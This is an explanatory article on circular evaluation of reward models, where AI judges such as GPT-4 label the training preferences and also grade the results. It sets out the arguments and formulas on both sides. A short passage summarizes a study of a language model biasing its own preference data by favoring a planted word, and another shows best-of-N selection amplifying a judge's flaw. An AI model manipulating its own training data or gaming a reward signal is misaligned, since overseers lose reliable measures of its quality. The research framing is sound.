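# Circular evaluation of reward models: when AI judges supply both the training labels and the test

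## How reward models are trained and tested, and how one AI judge can do both jobs

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Developers use reward models to shape the behavior of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in tasks where no simple rule separates a good answer from a poor one. A reward model is trained on many pairs of answers, with the better one in each pair marked, and learns to predict those choices. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better answers. Since 2023, developers have often used another language model instead, an AI judge such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which is faster and far cheaper than people.

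AI judges also run many of the tests that developers use to check whether training worked. If the same judge, or a closely related model, supplies both the training preferences and the test verdicts, the evaluation is circular. A high score may then mean that the reward model has learned to recognize good answers, or only that it has learned to match the judge's preferences.

### Preference pairs and the training loss

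The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". The pair doesn't include the labeler's reason for the choice. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and one answer is two sentences long while the other fills a page with headings and lists. A labeler who values thoroughness will choose the long answer, and a labeler in a hurry will choose the short one.

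To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which would normally predict the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. Training then relies on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the version that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, and the probability that the labeler prefers A is

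P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula converts the difference of 1 into a 73% probability that the labeler prefers A. If the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.31, and further training widens the gap a little. At a gap of 3, the loss would be 0.05. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly.

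Truth and usefulness affect this calculation only through the labeler's choices, and a labeler with different preferences would produce a different reward model from the same prompts and answers. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices therefore predicts what GPT-4 would choose, and how well it judges answers depends on how good those choices were.

### Testing by accuracy and testing by results

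The direct way to test a reward model is to give it new pairs of answers and count how often it scores the right one higher. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for this purpose. The reward model scores each answer separately, and guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The pairs cover ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety (where the right answer is sometimes a refusal) and reasoning, which includes working code paired with the same code containing a bug. The benchmark also includes older test sets with human labels.

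A gold label is the verdict that a test counts as correct. A program can determine it for buggy code, but chat responses need a person or a model to judge them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 judged some of the harder chat pairs in RewardBench. Human gold labels are also flawed, because people disagree. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy in some widely used human-labeled sets at between 60 and 70%.

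The indirect way is to put the reward model to work and look at the result. The language model whose answers it steers is the policy model, and there are three common ways of doing the steering:

- In best-of-N selection the policy model writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. No further training takes place.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.
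- Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy model on the preference pairs directly. The labeler's taste still gets in, because the pairs carry it.

Someone then has to judge whether the answers have improved. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tests for this. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that range from writing to mathematics. An AI judge, typically GPT-4, grades each answer out of 10 or compares two answers side by side. Chatbot Arena (now Arena) uses human judges. A visitor to the website asks two anonymous models the same question, votes for the better answer, and only then learns which models they were. The site uses the votes to rank the models.

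AlpacaEval is an automatic test with 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline model both respond to each instruction, a judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. In that version, telling GPT-4 Turbo to be detailed instead of concise raised its original win rate against its own standard answers from 22.9% to 64.3%. The paper corrects for this with a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length, which narrows the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

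Arena-Hard tests models on prompts from Chatbot Arena and uses an AI judge to assess their answers. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Arena users, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500. A judge such as GPT-4 Turbo then compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. It makes each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because AI judges tend to favor answers in a particular position.

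### Where the judge enters

Setting up an AI judge takes little more than a written instruction. The MT-Bench template, which Lambert reproduces, instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, ignore the order and length of the answers, and end with a verdict of A, B or a tie. According to Lambert, after AI judges had worked for grading chatbots, many researchers also began using them to create preference data. As a result, the same model came to be used for both training and testing.

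An AI judge can write some of the answers that go into the pairs, label the training pairs, label the test pairs, and decide the final win rate. Two projects from late 2023 show how these roles combine.

The UltraFeedback dataset (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of 17 models that included GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues converted the scores into about 340,000 preference pairs and used them to train a reward model, UltraRM. Its main version was also trained on three datasets of human preferences, so GPT-4 was a large influence on it but not the only one.

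Cui and colleagues then tested UltraRM without the AI judge, using four sets of human-labeled pairs. It reached an average accuracy of 71.0%, and a version trained on UltraFeedback alone reached 66.8%. These results are not circular, and they are respectable given that disagreement among humans limits the accuracy a model can reach.

GPT-4 had scored the training answers, and it also judged all the comparisons used to measure how much the training helped. The policy model, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot called UltraLM, had a win rate of 76.5% against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval when it gave a single answer. The win rate rose to 91.5% when UltraRM chose the best of 16 answers. PPO training with UltraRM raised UltraLM's average win rate over three test sets from 52.9% to 69.7%.

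The other project's dataset, Nectar, has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, and GPT-4 was one of the models that wrote the answers. GPT-4 also ranked the seven answers to each prompt, which gives 21 pairs per prompt and about 3.8 million in all. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists both Nectar and UltraFeedback as examples of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which is RLHF with AI feedback in place of human feedback.

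In *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues used a reward model trained on Nectar to improve an existing chatbot, Openchat 3.5. Its score on MT-Bench rose from 7.81 to 8.09 and its win rate on AlpacaEval from 88.5% to 92.0%. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks. In *Starling-RM-34B*, which describes a larger reward model trained on the same data, they warn that the model is likely to lean toward GPT-4's preferences, including longer answers and certain formats.

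Scores on tests with fixed correct answers barely changed in either project. UltraLM's average over nine such benchmarks rose from 63.3% to 64.3% after PPO, while Starling's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 64.3% to 63.9%. These results don't show that the GPT-4 scores were wrong, because preference training mostly changes how a model presents information, and a multiple-choice test would miss a real gain in clarity or helpfulness. But the evidence for a large improvement came from GPT-4's scores, plus whatever human checks the teams had added.

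### Degrees of dependence

In both projects, the same model, GPT-4, supplied the training labels and did the grading. The dependence is somewhat looser when the judge is a different model from the same developer. For example, a team might train on GPT-4's labels and report a win rate from the newer version of AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. The two models probably share many of the same tendencies.

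*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the inflated scores that a judge gives to models trained on data from a related model. It also counts two models as related by "inheritance", even across companies, if one is a retrained version of the other or has learned from text the other produced. A judge from a rival company could be related to GPT-4 in this way without anyone outside knowing, since most developers do not disclose their training data.

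Even a judge with no such link may share the training judge's preferences. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the list that added no information. Claude-v1, from Anthropic, and GPT-3.5, from OpenAI, each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases. GPT-4 did so in two. Two judges from different companies can thus agree because they share a weakness, so a second judge's agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

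Cui and colleagues took 266 comparisons that GPT-4 had already judged, all involving their own models, and had Claude-3 Sonnet and three human annotators judge them too. The models' average win rate was 67.3% with GPT-4, 76.1% with Claude-3 and 64.3% with the human majority. Claude-3 gave the highest rate even though it had played no part in the training. This may be partly because it tends to avoid ties, and 266 pairs across three test sets is a small sample. The similar averages from GPT-4 and the annotators also hide larger disagreements in opposite directions. On one test set the annotators gave the models a win rate 11 points higher than GPT-4 did, and on another a rate nearly 15 points lower.

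### Why this is not ordinary contamination

Circular evaluation can inflate a reward model's score even when every test prompt is new, because the model learns an AI judge's preferences in training and is then tested on how well it matches them. This differs from contamination, a long-standing concern in machine learning, in which a model scores well because test items appeared in its training data.

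UltraFeedback shows that contamination and circularity are separate problems. Cui and colleagues checked their training prompts for contamination, which was sensible because two of their three chatbot tests drew on the same prompt collections as the training data. They also left out two rival reward models' results on one human-labeled set because those models had trained on it. Neither precaution changed the fact that GPT-4 was grading a model shaped by its own scores. Contamination can also occur without circularity, as when a human-labeled test set leaks into the training data. Fresh prompts solve contamination, but removing circularity requires verdicts from a different source.

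Researchers disagree about how much the circularity matters in practice. Some consider AI-judged scores a fair stand-in for human judgment, since Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Critics answer that a shared judge inflates the scores. Wang and colleagues, for example, write that RewardBench's GPT-4-labeled pairs favor reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Others argue that human votes are also a flawed yardstick, so a disagreement between the judge and the voters does not by itself show which is wrong. Dubois and colleagues caution that internet users may respond more to surface features than to qualities such as factual accuracy.

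## The view that AI-judged scores are a fair stand-in for human judgment

In ordinary RLHF, a company hires a pool of annotators, trains a reward model on most of their choices, and tests it on the rest. The training and test labels come from the same source, but this seems harmless because the reward model is supposed to learn those annotators' preferences. Those who accept AI-judged scores extend this reasoning to GPT-4 and its successors. They argue that if the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, it is in effect one more annotator, and a reward model that predicts its choices also predicts human choices. On this view, using the same judge for training and testing does little harm and saves a great deal of money.

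Suppose the judge matches people on 85% of pairs and the reward model matches the judge on 90%. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the reward model matches people on 78% of pairs: 76.5% where it follows the judge and the judge is right, plus 1.5% where it departs from the judge and the judge is wrong. The figure is 75% in the worst case, where the reward model departs from the judge only when the judge is right, and 95% in the best case, where it departs only when the judge is wrong. A test labeled by the judge would give 90% in all three cases. The circular score is therefore a loose guide, but even 75% is not far below the rate at which people agree with one another, so the defense holds as long as the judge does match people on about 85% of pairs.

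### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

The 85% comes from Zheng and colleagues, who had six models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions. The models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training. The researchers collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. For answers to the opening questions, GPT-4's verdict matched a human vote on the same comparison 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time.

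Those figures leave out ties, which removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Guessing would give 33%. GPT-4's results were similar on a sample of about 3,000 arena votes, at 87% without ties and 64% with them. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people as often as another person would have, which is enough for the argument. When a labeler disagreed with GPT-4, the team also showed them GPT-4's verdict. Labelers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%, though a fluent explanation might persuade people whether or not it is right.

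The agreement rate depends heavily on which models are compared. In the same study it rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and a set that compares GPT-4 with LLaMA-13B contains many easy comparisons. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 and arena voters agreed 68% of the time when both picked a winner (2,298 agreements and 1,102 disagreements).

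Much of the fall from 87% probably happened because the models in the arena had become more alike in quality and the studies treated uncertain verdicts differently. Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places, which removed many hard cases from the 87% figure. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in one random order and declared a tie in only 4.25% of cases, so hard cases remained in its agreement figure.

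### Models trained on AI labels, with people as judges

Training a model on AI labels and then asking people to judge the result is a more direct test than measuring agreement rates. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator in which OpenAI's models take the place of crowdworkers. They ran the main training methods twice, once with simulated annotators labeling the training pairs and scoring the finished models, and once with crowdworkers doing both.

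The simulated run was circular by design, but its scores mostly did not lead to the wrong choice of method. The two runs ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 (1 means identical rankings). Part of that agreement comes from ready-made models such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA 7B, which almost any judge would put at opposite ends of the ranking. Without the ready-made models, the correlation is 0.94, equivalent to one neighboring pair among the remaining six swapping places. This is probably the best evidence that researchers can choose between methods using the same judge for training and testing.

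The win rates themselves were less reliable. ChatGPT beat the baseline model 61% of the time according to the simulated annotators and 53% according to people. For models trained with PPO, the error went the other way, with a win rate of 47% in the simulated run and 55% in the human one.

The simulator also needed deliberate noise to behave like people. It used 13 differently prompted annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. Before the flipping, this pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth crowdworker. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often, but its results were misleading when it did both the labeling and the scoring. With human labels and human scoring, win rates first rose and then fell as training pushed the reward higher, a pattern called over-optimization, but with the single GPT-4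 prompt they didn't fall. Dubois and colleagues warn that a researcher would wrongly conclude that training could safely continue for much longer. They suspect that inconsistent human labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to over-optimize. Since the labels and the scorer changed together, the experiment can't separate the effect of GPT-4's more consistent labels from the effect of GPT-4 grading a model trained on its own preferences.

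Crowdworkers also judged models trained on simulated labels. The starting model had a 44% win rate. PPO raised it to 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and to 55% with human labels, so the AI labels produced a little over half the improvement that human labels did. The noisy labels that made the simulator realistic produced no improvement, with a win rate of 43%.

A larger comparison at Google produced results more favorable to AI labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used the large version of PaLM 2 to label preference pairs, trained small PaLM 2 models on either those labels or human ones, and had people judge the results. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on human-labeled pairs and the raters' verdicts on the final policy models.

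| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Final model, human labels | Final model, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 79.3% | 74.2% | preferred to baseline 73% of the time | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | preferred to baseline 64% of the time | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% of answers harmless | 88% |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred the AI-trained model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and raters tend to prefer longer ones. Correcting for length lowered the summary win rates to 59% with AI labels and 61% with human labels, which are still almost equal.

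The AI-labeled reward models were less accurate on human pairs than the human-labeled ones in all three tasks, yet the policy models trained with them were as good or better. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on human pairs only imperfectly indicates how useful a reward model is. They point out that the human-labeled reward models had an advantage on this test because their training pairs came from the same collection of human preferences as the test pairs.

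These results support using AI judges to label training data, but defending AI-judged scores also requires evidence that AI judges score the test fairly. People did the final judging, so there was no AI-judged win rate to check, and the study can't show whether PaLM 2 would have fairly scored models trained on its own labels. A lab could reasonably train on AI labels because of this evidence and still want human judgments for the test.

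### Ranking models and judging single pairs

The usual evidence for the test itself is a correlation between leaderboards. The length-controlled AlpacaEval paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the benchmark's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's, up from 0.94 before the length correction. Arena-Hard's developers report a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings. These correlations are compatible with a judge disagreeing with voters on about a third of pairs, as GPT-4.1 did.

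Suppose people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and the judge matches the human choice on two thirds of pairs, with random errors on the rest. The judge will then prefer A about 53% of the time (two thirds of 60%, plus one third of 40%). That margin is small, but random errors average out over many questions, so with 2,000 questions the judge will rank A above B more than 99% of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o matches arena votes on 67.7% of single pairs, and its ranking of models has a 96% rank correlation with the ranking from those votes.

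A reward model learns from individual pairs of answers, not from the average over thousands of questions that makes a leaderboard look accurate. A high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its training labels. The pairs are also harder to judge than those behind a leaderboard, because the two answers tend to differ less. Training data often pairs two answers from the same policy model, and best-of-N selection always compares answers from one model. In the MT-Bench study, agreement between the AI judge and humans was lowest for closely matched models.

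Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how much harder such comparisons are. For each of 650 questions, they prepared two sets of six answers, one from six models of very different ability and the other entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges compared every pair in both orders. They were roughly three times as inconsistent on the answers from a single model, and even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of these difficult cases.

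Inconsistency alone need not ruin a reward model, because with enough data, random mistakes in the labels largely cancel out in training, as they do in a ranking. Systematic mistakes do more damage. If a judge gives higher scores to answers with bold text, a leaderboard may hardly change, provided that all the models use about the same amount of it. But a reward model trained on that judge's choices will learn to reward bold text, the policy model will learn to produce more of it, and the same judge will then give the result higher scores. The harm from a shared judge therefore depends less on how often it disagrees with people than on whether its disagreements follow a pattern.

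### Agreement between models from different companies

Some researchers now address this worry by checking their judge against models from other companies. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies how a language model can bias the preference data used to train it by making its answers better when they contain, for example, the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranks four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst become a training pair. GPT-4.1 also determines the trained models' win rates, so the evaluation of answer quality is circular.

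The team defends GPT-4.1's win-rate verdicts by measuring their agreement with other models' verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.77 with a Gemini model (the main text names Gemini 3 Pro, the appendix Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 0.71 with Claude Sonnet 4. Agreement was weaker on the rankings behind the training labels. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of answers, was 0.48 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 with Claude Haiku 4.5, so the models put about three quarters of pairs in the same order. Agreement was probably higher on the best and worst answers, the only ones the team used for training.

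High agreement makes it unlikely that the verdicts are mostly noise or that they reflect a quirk found only in GPT-4.1. But kappa can be just as high when two judges make the same mistake, as Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 did with the padded lists in the MT-Bench study.

In arena data from 2023, when GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude gave firm verdicts, any two of them agreed 94 to 96% of the time, but they agreed with voters only 83 to 87% of the time. Two judges that each matched voters 85% of the time would agree with each other about 75% of the time if their errors were unrelated. Careless voting may explain some of the extra agreement, since competent judges would all disagree with a voter who carelessly picked the worse answer. We can't tell from these rates alone how much comes from careless voting and how much from a bias the judges share.

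One way to separate them is to check whether features of the answers predict the disagreements, since carelessness should leave no such pattern. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for six AI judges on a sample of 5,000 arena questions. All six gave less credit than voters did for length and for creative or engaging writing, and more credit for bold text. The team suggests that the judges inherited common biases from similar training data and methods. The six are not fully independent, since three come from OpenAI and another is a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which is also among the six. The differences were not statistically significant on technical questions, although splitting the sample made them harder to detect.

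The result for length is surprising because length-controlled AlpacaEval was designed to correct for judges supposedly overvaluing long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues think the results conflict because they compared verdicts on single pairs of answers, whereas AlpacaEval's developers compared whole models. A correction that improves a leaderboard could therefore make the labels for single pairs agree less with human preferences.

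Hahm and colleagues rely little on AI-judged scores. Their main result, that training makes the planted word far more common, comes from counting the word, so a judge can't inflate it. They also had 20 crowdworkers choose the best and worst answers for 1,000 prompts. Like GPT-4.1, the crowdworkers usually preferred the answers with the planted word, which were better written. Only the claim that training improved answer quality depends on GPT-4.1's win rates, and the defense of those win rates is that other models agree with them.

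### Specialist work

The founding studies used everyday requests and short summaries, which most people can judge. AI judges tend to agree less with people when the task requires close checking or expertise. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) gave AI judges 7,793 news summaries and asked whether the source article supported each one. The judges matched the human ratings 70 to 74% of the time.

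This result meets the standard of the original argument, since the human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. But a smaller model trained specifically on such ratings correlated better with the human verdicts (0.59) than the best AI judge did (0.50). Gehrmann leaves open whether the ratings contained real information that the judges missed or the smaller model had learned the raters' habits. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, so here too, models from rival companies agreed with each other more than with people.

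The gap between AI and human judgment is larger when experts assess research. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs, and guessing would match it in 50%. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal in 60% of pairs, and the other leading models did so in about 41% to 60%.

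With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the order of the models is nearly meaningless. The gap between the best model and the researchers is harder to dismiss. The researchers' 77% is an estimate that combines scores from different people, but agreement was higher, at 83%, on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

Part of the gap arises because the models focused on how well each proposal answered its short prompt about a research problem, although the rubric told judges not to. Baig and colleagues found that when both proposals in a pair answered the same prompt, the prompt appeared to drive 42% of the models' decisions. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn to favor proposals that stick closely to the prompt,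 and that preference would be scored as good research judgment on a test labeled by the same judge.

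## The view that a shared judge inflates the scores

Critics of circular evaluation argue that a shared judge gives a reward model credit for copying the judge's mistakes. A reward model learns to predict its labeler's choices, including the wrong ones. If GPT-4 tends to pick a long, padded answer over a short, correct one, a reward model trained on its labels will tend to do the same. The model would lose points for this on a test with human labels, but gain points on a test labeled by GPT-4, which made the same mistake when it labeled the test. A rival model that picked the short answer would lose points on GPT-4's test, so a shared judge can rank the worse model higher as well as raise its score.

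### The critics and their claims

The clearest statement of this view is in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, who build their HelpSteer datasets from human preferences. Their reward model led RewardBench in October 2024 but trailed its closest rival on the harder chat questions, mainly on those with gold labels from GPT-4. The rival's training data included pairs that GPT-4 had judged, and the NVIDIA team suggests that this is why it "can better model GPT-4 judgements". They offer this as one possible explanation, though it is convenient for them because it accounts for their own model's weakest result.

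Wang and colleagues extended the criticism to training data in a later paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They argue that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of any dataset it labels. They put that accuracy at 86.0% on RewardBench, well below that of the best reward models trained on human labels. By their own argument, this figure may be too high, because GPT-4 supplied some of the benchmark's gold labels.

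They also advise against using RewardBench to compare the best reward models, partly because of the GPT-4 labels and partly because top scores have passed 95%. The two leading models of October 2024 were 0.3 points apart, close enough for a little inflation to change their order. Because the overall score is the average of four categories, just over one extra point in a single category would have closed the gap.

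Li and colleagues, who introduced the term preference leakage, make a broader claim about models trained on AI-generated data. They define leakage as occurring when a judge related to the model that produced the training data gives the trained model's answers a higher average score than an unrelated judge that is equally good at recognizing quality. They found leakage in most of the model pairs they tested, and attribute it to style, format and wording that the trained model has inherited and the related judge favors. They are mainly concerned with policy models that imitate a judge's writing, whereas the NVIDIA researchers are concerned with reward models that imitate its verdicts.

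Even critics of AI judges find them hard to avoid. HelpSteer2-Preference used its reward model to train chatbots, then tested them on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge each time. The preference labels came from people, so this was not circular in the usual way. But MT-Bench scores were also used to choose which version of a model to keep, which gave GPT-4 Turbo some influence over the models it then graded. The paper warns that GPT-4 Turbo may be too weak to assess answers from the strongest models.

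### How large the inflation can be

For reward models, a short calculation gives the exact size of the effect when the judge and people have each marked one answer in every test pair as better. Where they agree, the reward model is right by both standards or wrong by both, so these pairs add the same amount to both scores. Where they disagree, the reward model is right by one standard and wrong by the other.

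Let e be the share of pairs on which the judge and the human gold label differ, and let c be the share of those pairs on which the reward model sides with the judge. Let a be the share of the remaining pairs on which the reward model makes the same choice as both. Then

accuracy against the judge = (1 − e)a + ec

accuracy against humans = (1 − e)a + e(1 − c)

inflation = accuracy against the judge − accuracy against humans = e(2c − 1)

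The term with a cancels, so the inflation doesn't depend on how well the model does on pairs where the judge and people agree. If the model agrees with the judge in half of the disagreements, the two scores are equal. If it always agrees with the judge, the inflation reaches its maximum, e. If it agrees with people more often than with the judge, the inflation is negative and the AI-judged score is too low.

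Suppose that the judge and the people disagree on 20 of every 100 pairs, and that two reward models both match their shared choice on 90% of the other 80. On the 20 disputed pairs, the model trained on the judge's labels matches the judge 80% of the time, while the model trained on human labels does so 40% of the time.

| Per 100 pairs | AI-labeled model | Human-labeled model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches both judge and humans | 72 | 72 |
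| Sides with the judge against humans | 16 | 8 |
| Sides with humans against the judge | 4 | 12 |
| Accuracy against the judge | 88% | 80% |
| Accuracy against humans | 76% | 84% |

The AI-labeled model leads by eight points on the judge's test and trails by eight on the human test. The judge's test inflates the AI-labeled model's score by 12 points and lowers the human-labeled model's score by four, because that model's choices differ from the judge's, so the gap between them shifts by 16 points. In general, the gap between two models shifts by 2e times the difference in their c values. A comparison can therefore be wrong by up to 2e, twice the limit for a single score.

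The most a shared judge can inflate a score depends on how hard the pairs are. GPT-4 matched people on 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons without ties, which would cap the inflation of any one score at 15 points. GPT-4.1 matched arena voters 68% of the time, which would allow up to 32 points. If a judge labeled only part of a benchmark, only that part is inflated, so the average is inflated by less.

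The worst case in the earlier example used to defend AI-judged scores (90% measured against the judge's labels and 75% against people's) corresponds to c = 1. Defenders can fairly reply that a judge with a small e can inflate scores only by a limited amount. Critics can answer that differences of a few points often decide which reward model a developer uses.

### When a disagreement is not the judge's mistake

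The formula treats the human label as the truth, so calling the result "inflation" assumes that the judge is wrong whenever it disagrees with the humans. If a judge is always right and human labelers pick the wrong answer on a random 10% of pairs, a reward model that copies the judge perfectly would score 100% against the judge and 90% against the humans. The formula would give an inflation of 10 points, although the score against the judge is the accurate one.

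Human labels can be noisy enough for this to matter. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, raw agreement between annotators was 0.49 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It rose to 0.88 after the team kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and removed pairs on which opinions were widely spread or evenly balanced. Keeping the most similar annotations accounts for part of that rise, because it necessarily increases agreement. The filtering also removes many of the pairs on which a judge and a person could reasonably differ, so a test built this way will tend to have a smaller e than one built from unfiltered annotations.

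A high c is ambiguous in the same way, since the reward model may side with the judge because both are right. Suppose that GPT-4 was right in the 34% of MT-Bench disagreements in which people were willing to change their choice, and that people were right in the rest. The 12-point inflation in the example would then shrink to about eight points, assuming the reward model sides with the judge equally often whether the judge is right or wrong. If it sides with the judge more often when the judge is right, the real inflation would be smaller still.

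Questions with known answers avoid most of this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. The team then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, and the error changed sign as it does in the formula. Models less accurate than the key model scored too high, because the key counted shared mistakes as correct. More accurate models scored too low, because they lost points wherever they were right and the key was wrong.

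Kim and colleagues' results also complicate the critics' case, because their models shared mistakes even though none had been trained on another's verdicts for the test. A reward model's high c may therefore come from similar pretraining data, or from pairs that are hard for any language model, rather than from the judge's labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, a researcher would need to train two reward models from the same base model on the same pairs, one with the judge's labels and one with human labels, and compare their values of c.

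### Do models really copy a judge's mistakes?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) provides some evidence of copying, from experiments in which large models were trained on labels from smaller "supervisor" models. The large model often agreed with its supervisor on more items than the supervisor got right, which is possible only if it had copied some mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the trained model agrees with it on 80%, the two must share mistakes on at least 10% of items.

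The experiments included reward models trained on comparisons collected for ChatGPT. When the trained model was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. With longer training, it learned more of the supervisor's errors.

However, the trained models copied far from all of their supervisor's mistakes. Larger models copied fewer than smaller ones did, and they could become more accurate than the supervisor. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels could therefore become more accurate than GPT-4. But these experiments trained models that were stronger than their supervisors, whereas GPT-4 usually labeled data for much smaller reward models. If the trend extends to models weaker than their supervisor, those reward models would copy more of GPT-4's mistakes.

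### What a second judge can miss

Li and colleagues' definition of leakage is narrower than e(2c − 1). It doesn't count a mistake that the related and unrelated judges both make, even if people would object to the mistake.

Such shared mistakes are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. At that correlation, the ten judges provide only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, by the standard formula for correlated measurements, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the calculation ignored the shared errors.

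In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's true accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge, although disagreement among the human raters may explain part of that result.

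A low leakage score shows only that the related judge is not much more generous than the comparison judge, so its scores could still be higher than people would give.

### How optimization could widen the gap

The formula applies to a fixed set of answers, but training a policy model changes the answers. Suppose a judge overrates answers that contain an invented quotation, and the reward model has learned to do the same. If 5% of the policy model's answers contain one, the flaw affects few comparisons. But if the reward model picks the best of 16 answers and always ranks an answer with an invented quotation first, the selected answer will have the flaw for 56% of prompts, because that is how often at least one of the 16 has it (1 − 0.95^16). The judge and people will then disagree much more often, which raises both e and the limit on inflation, while the judge's own scores improve.

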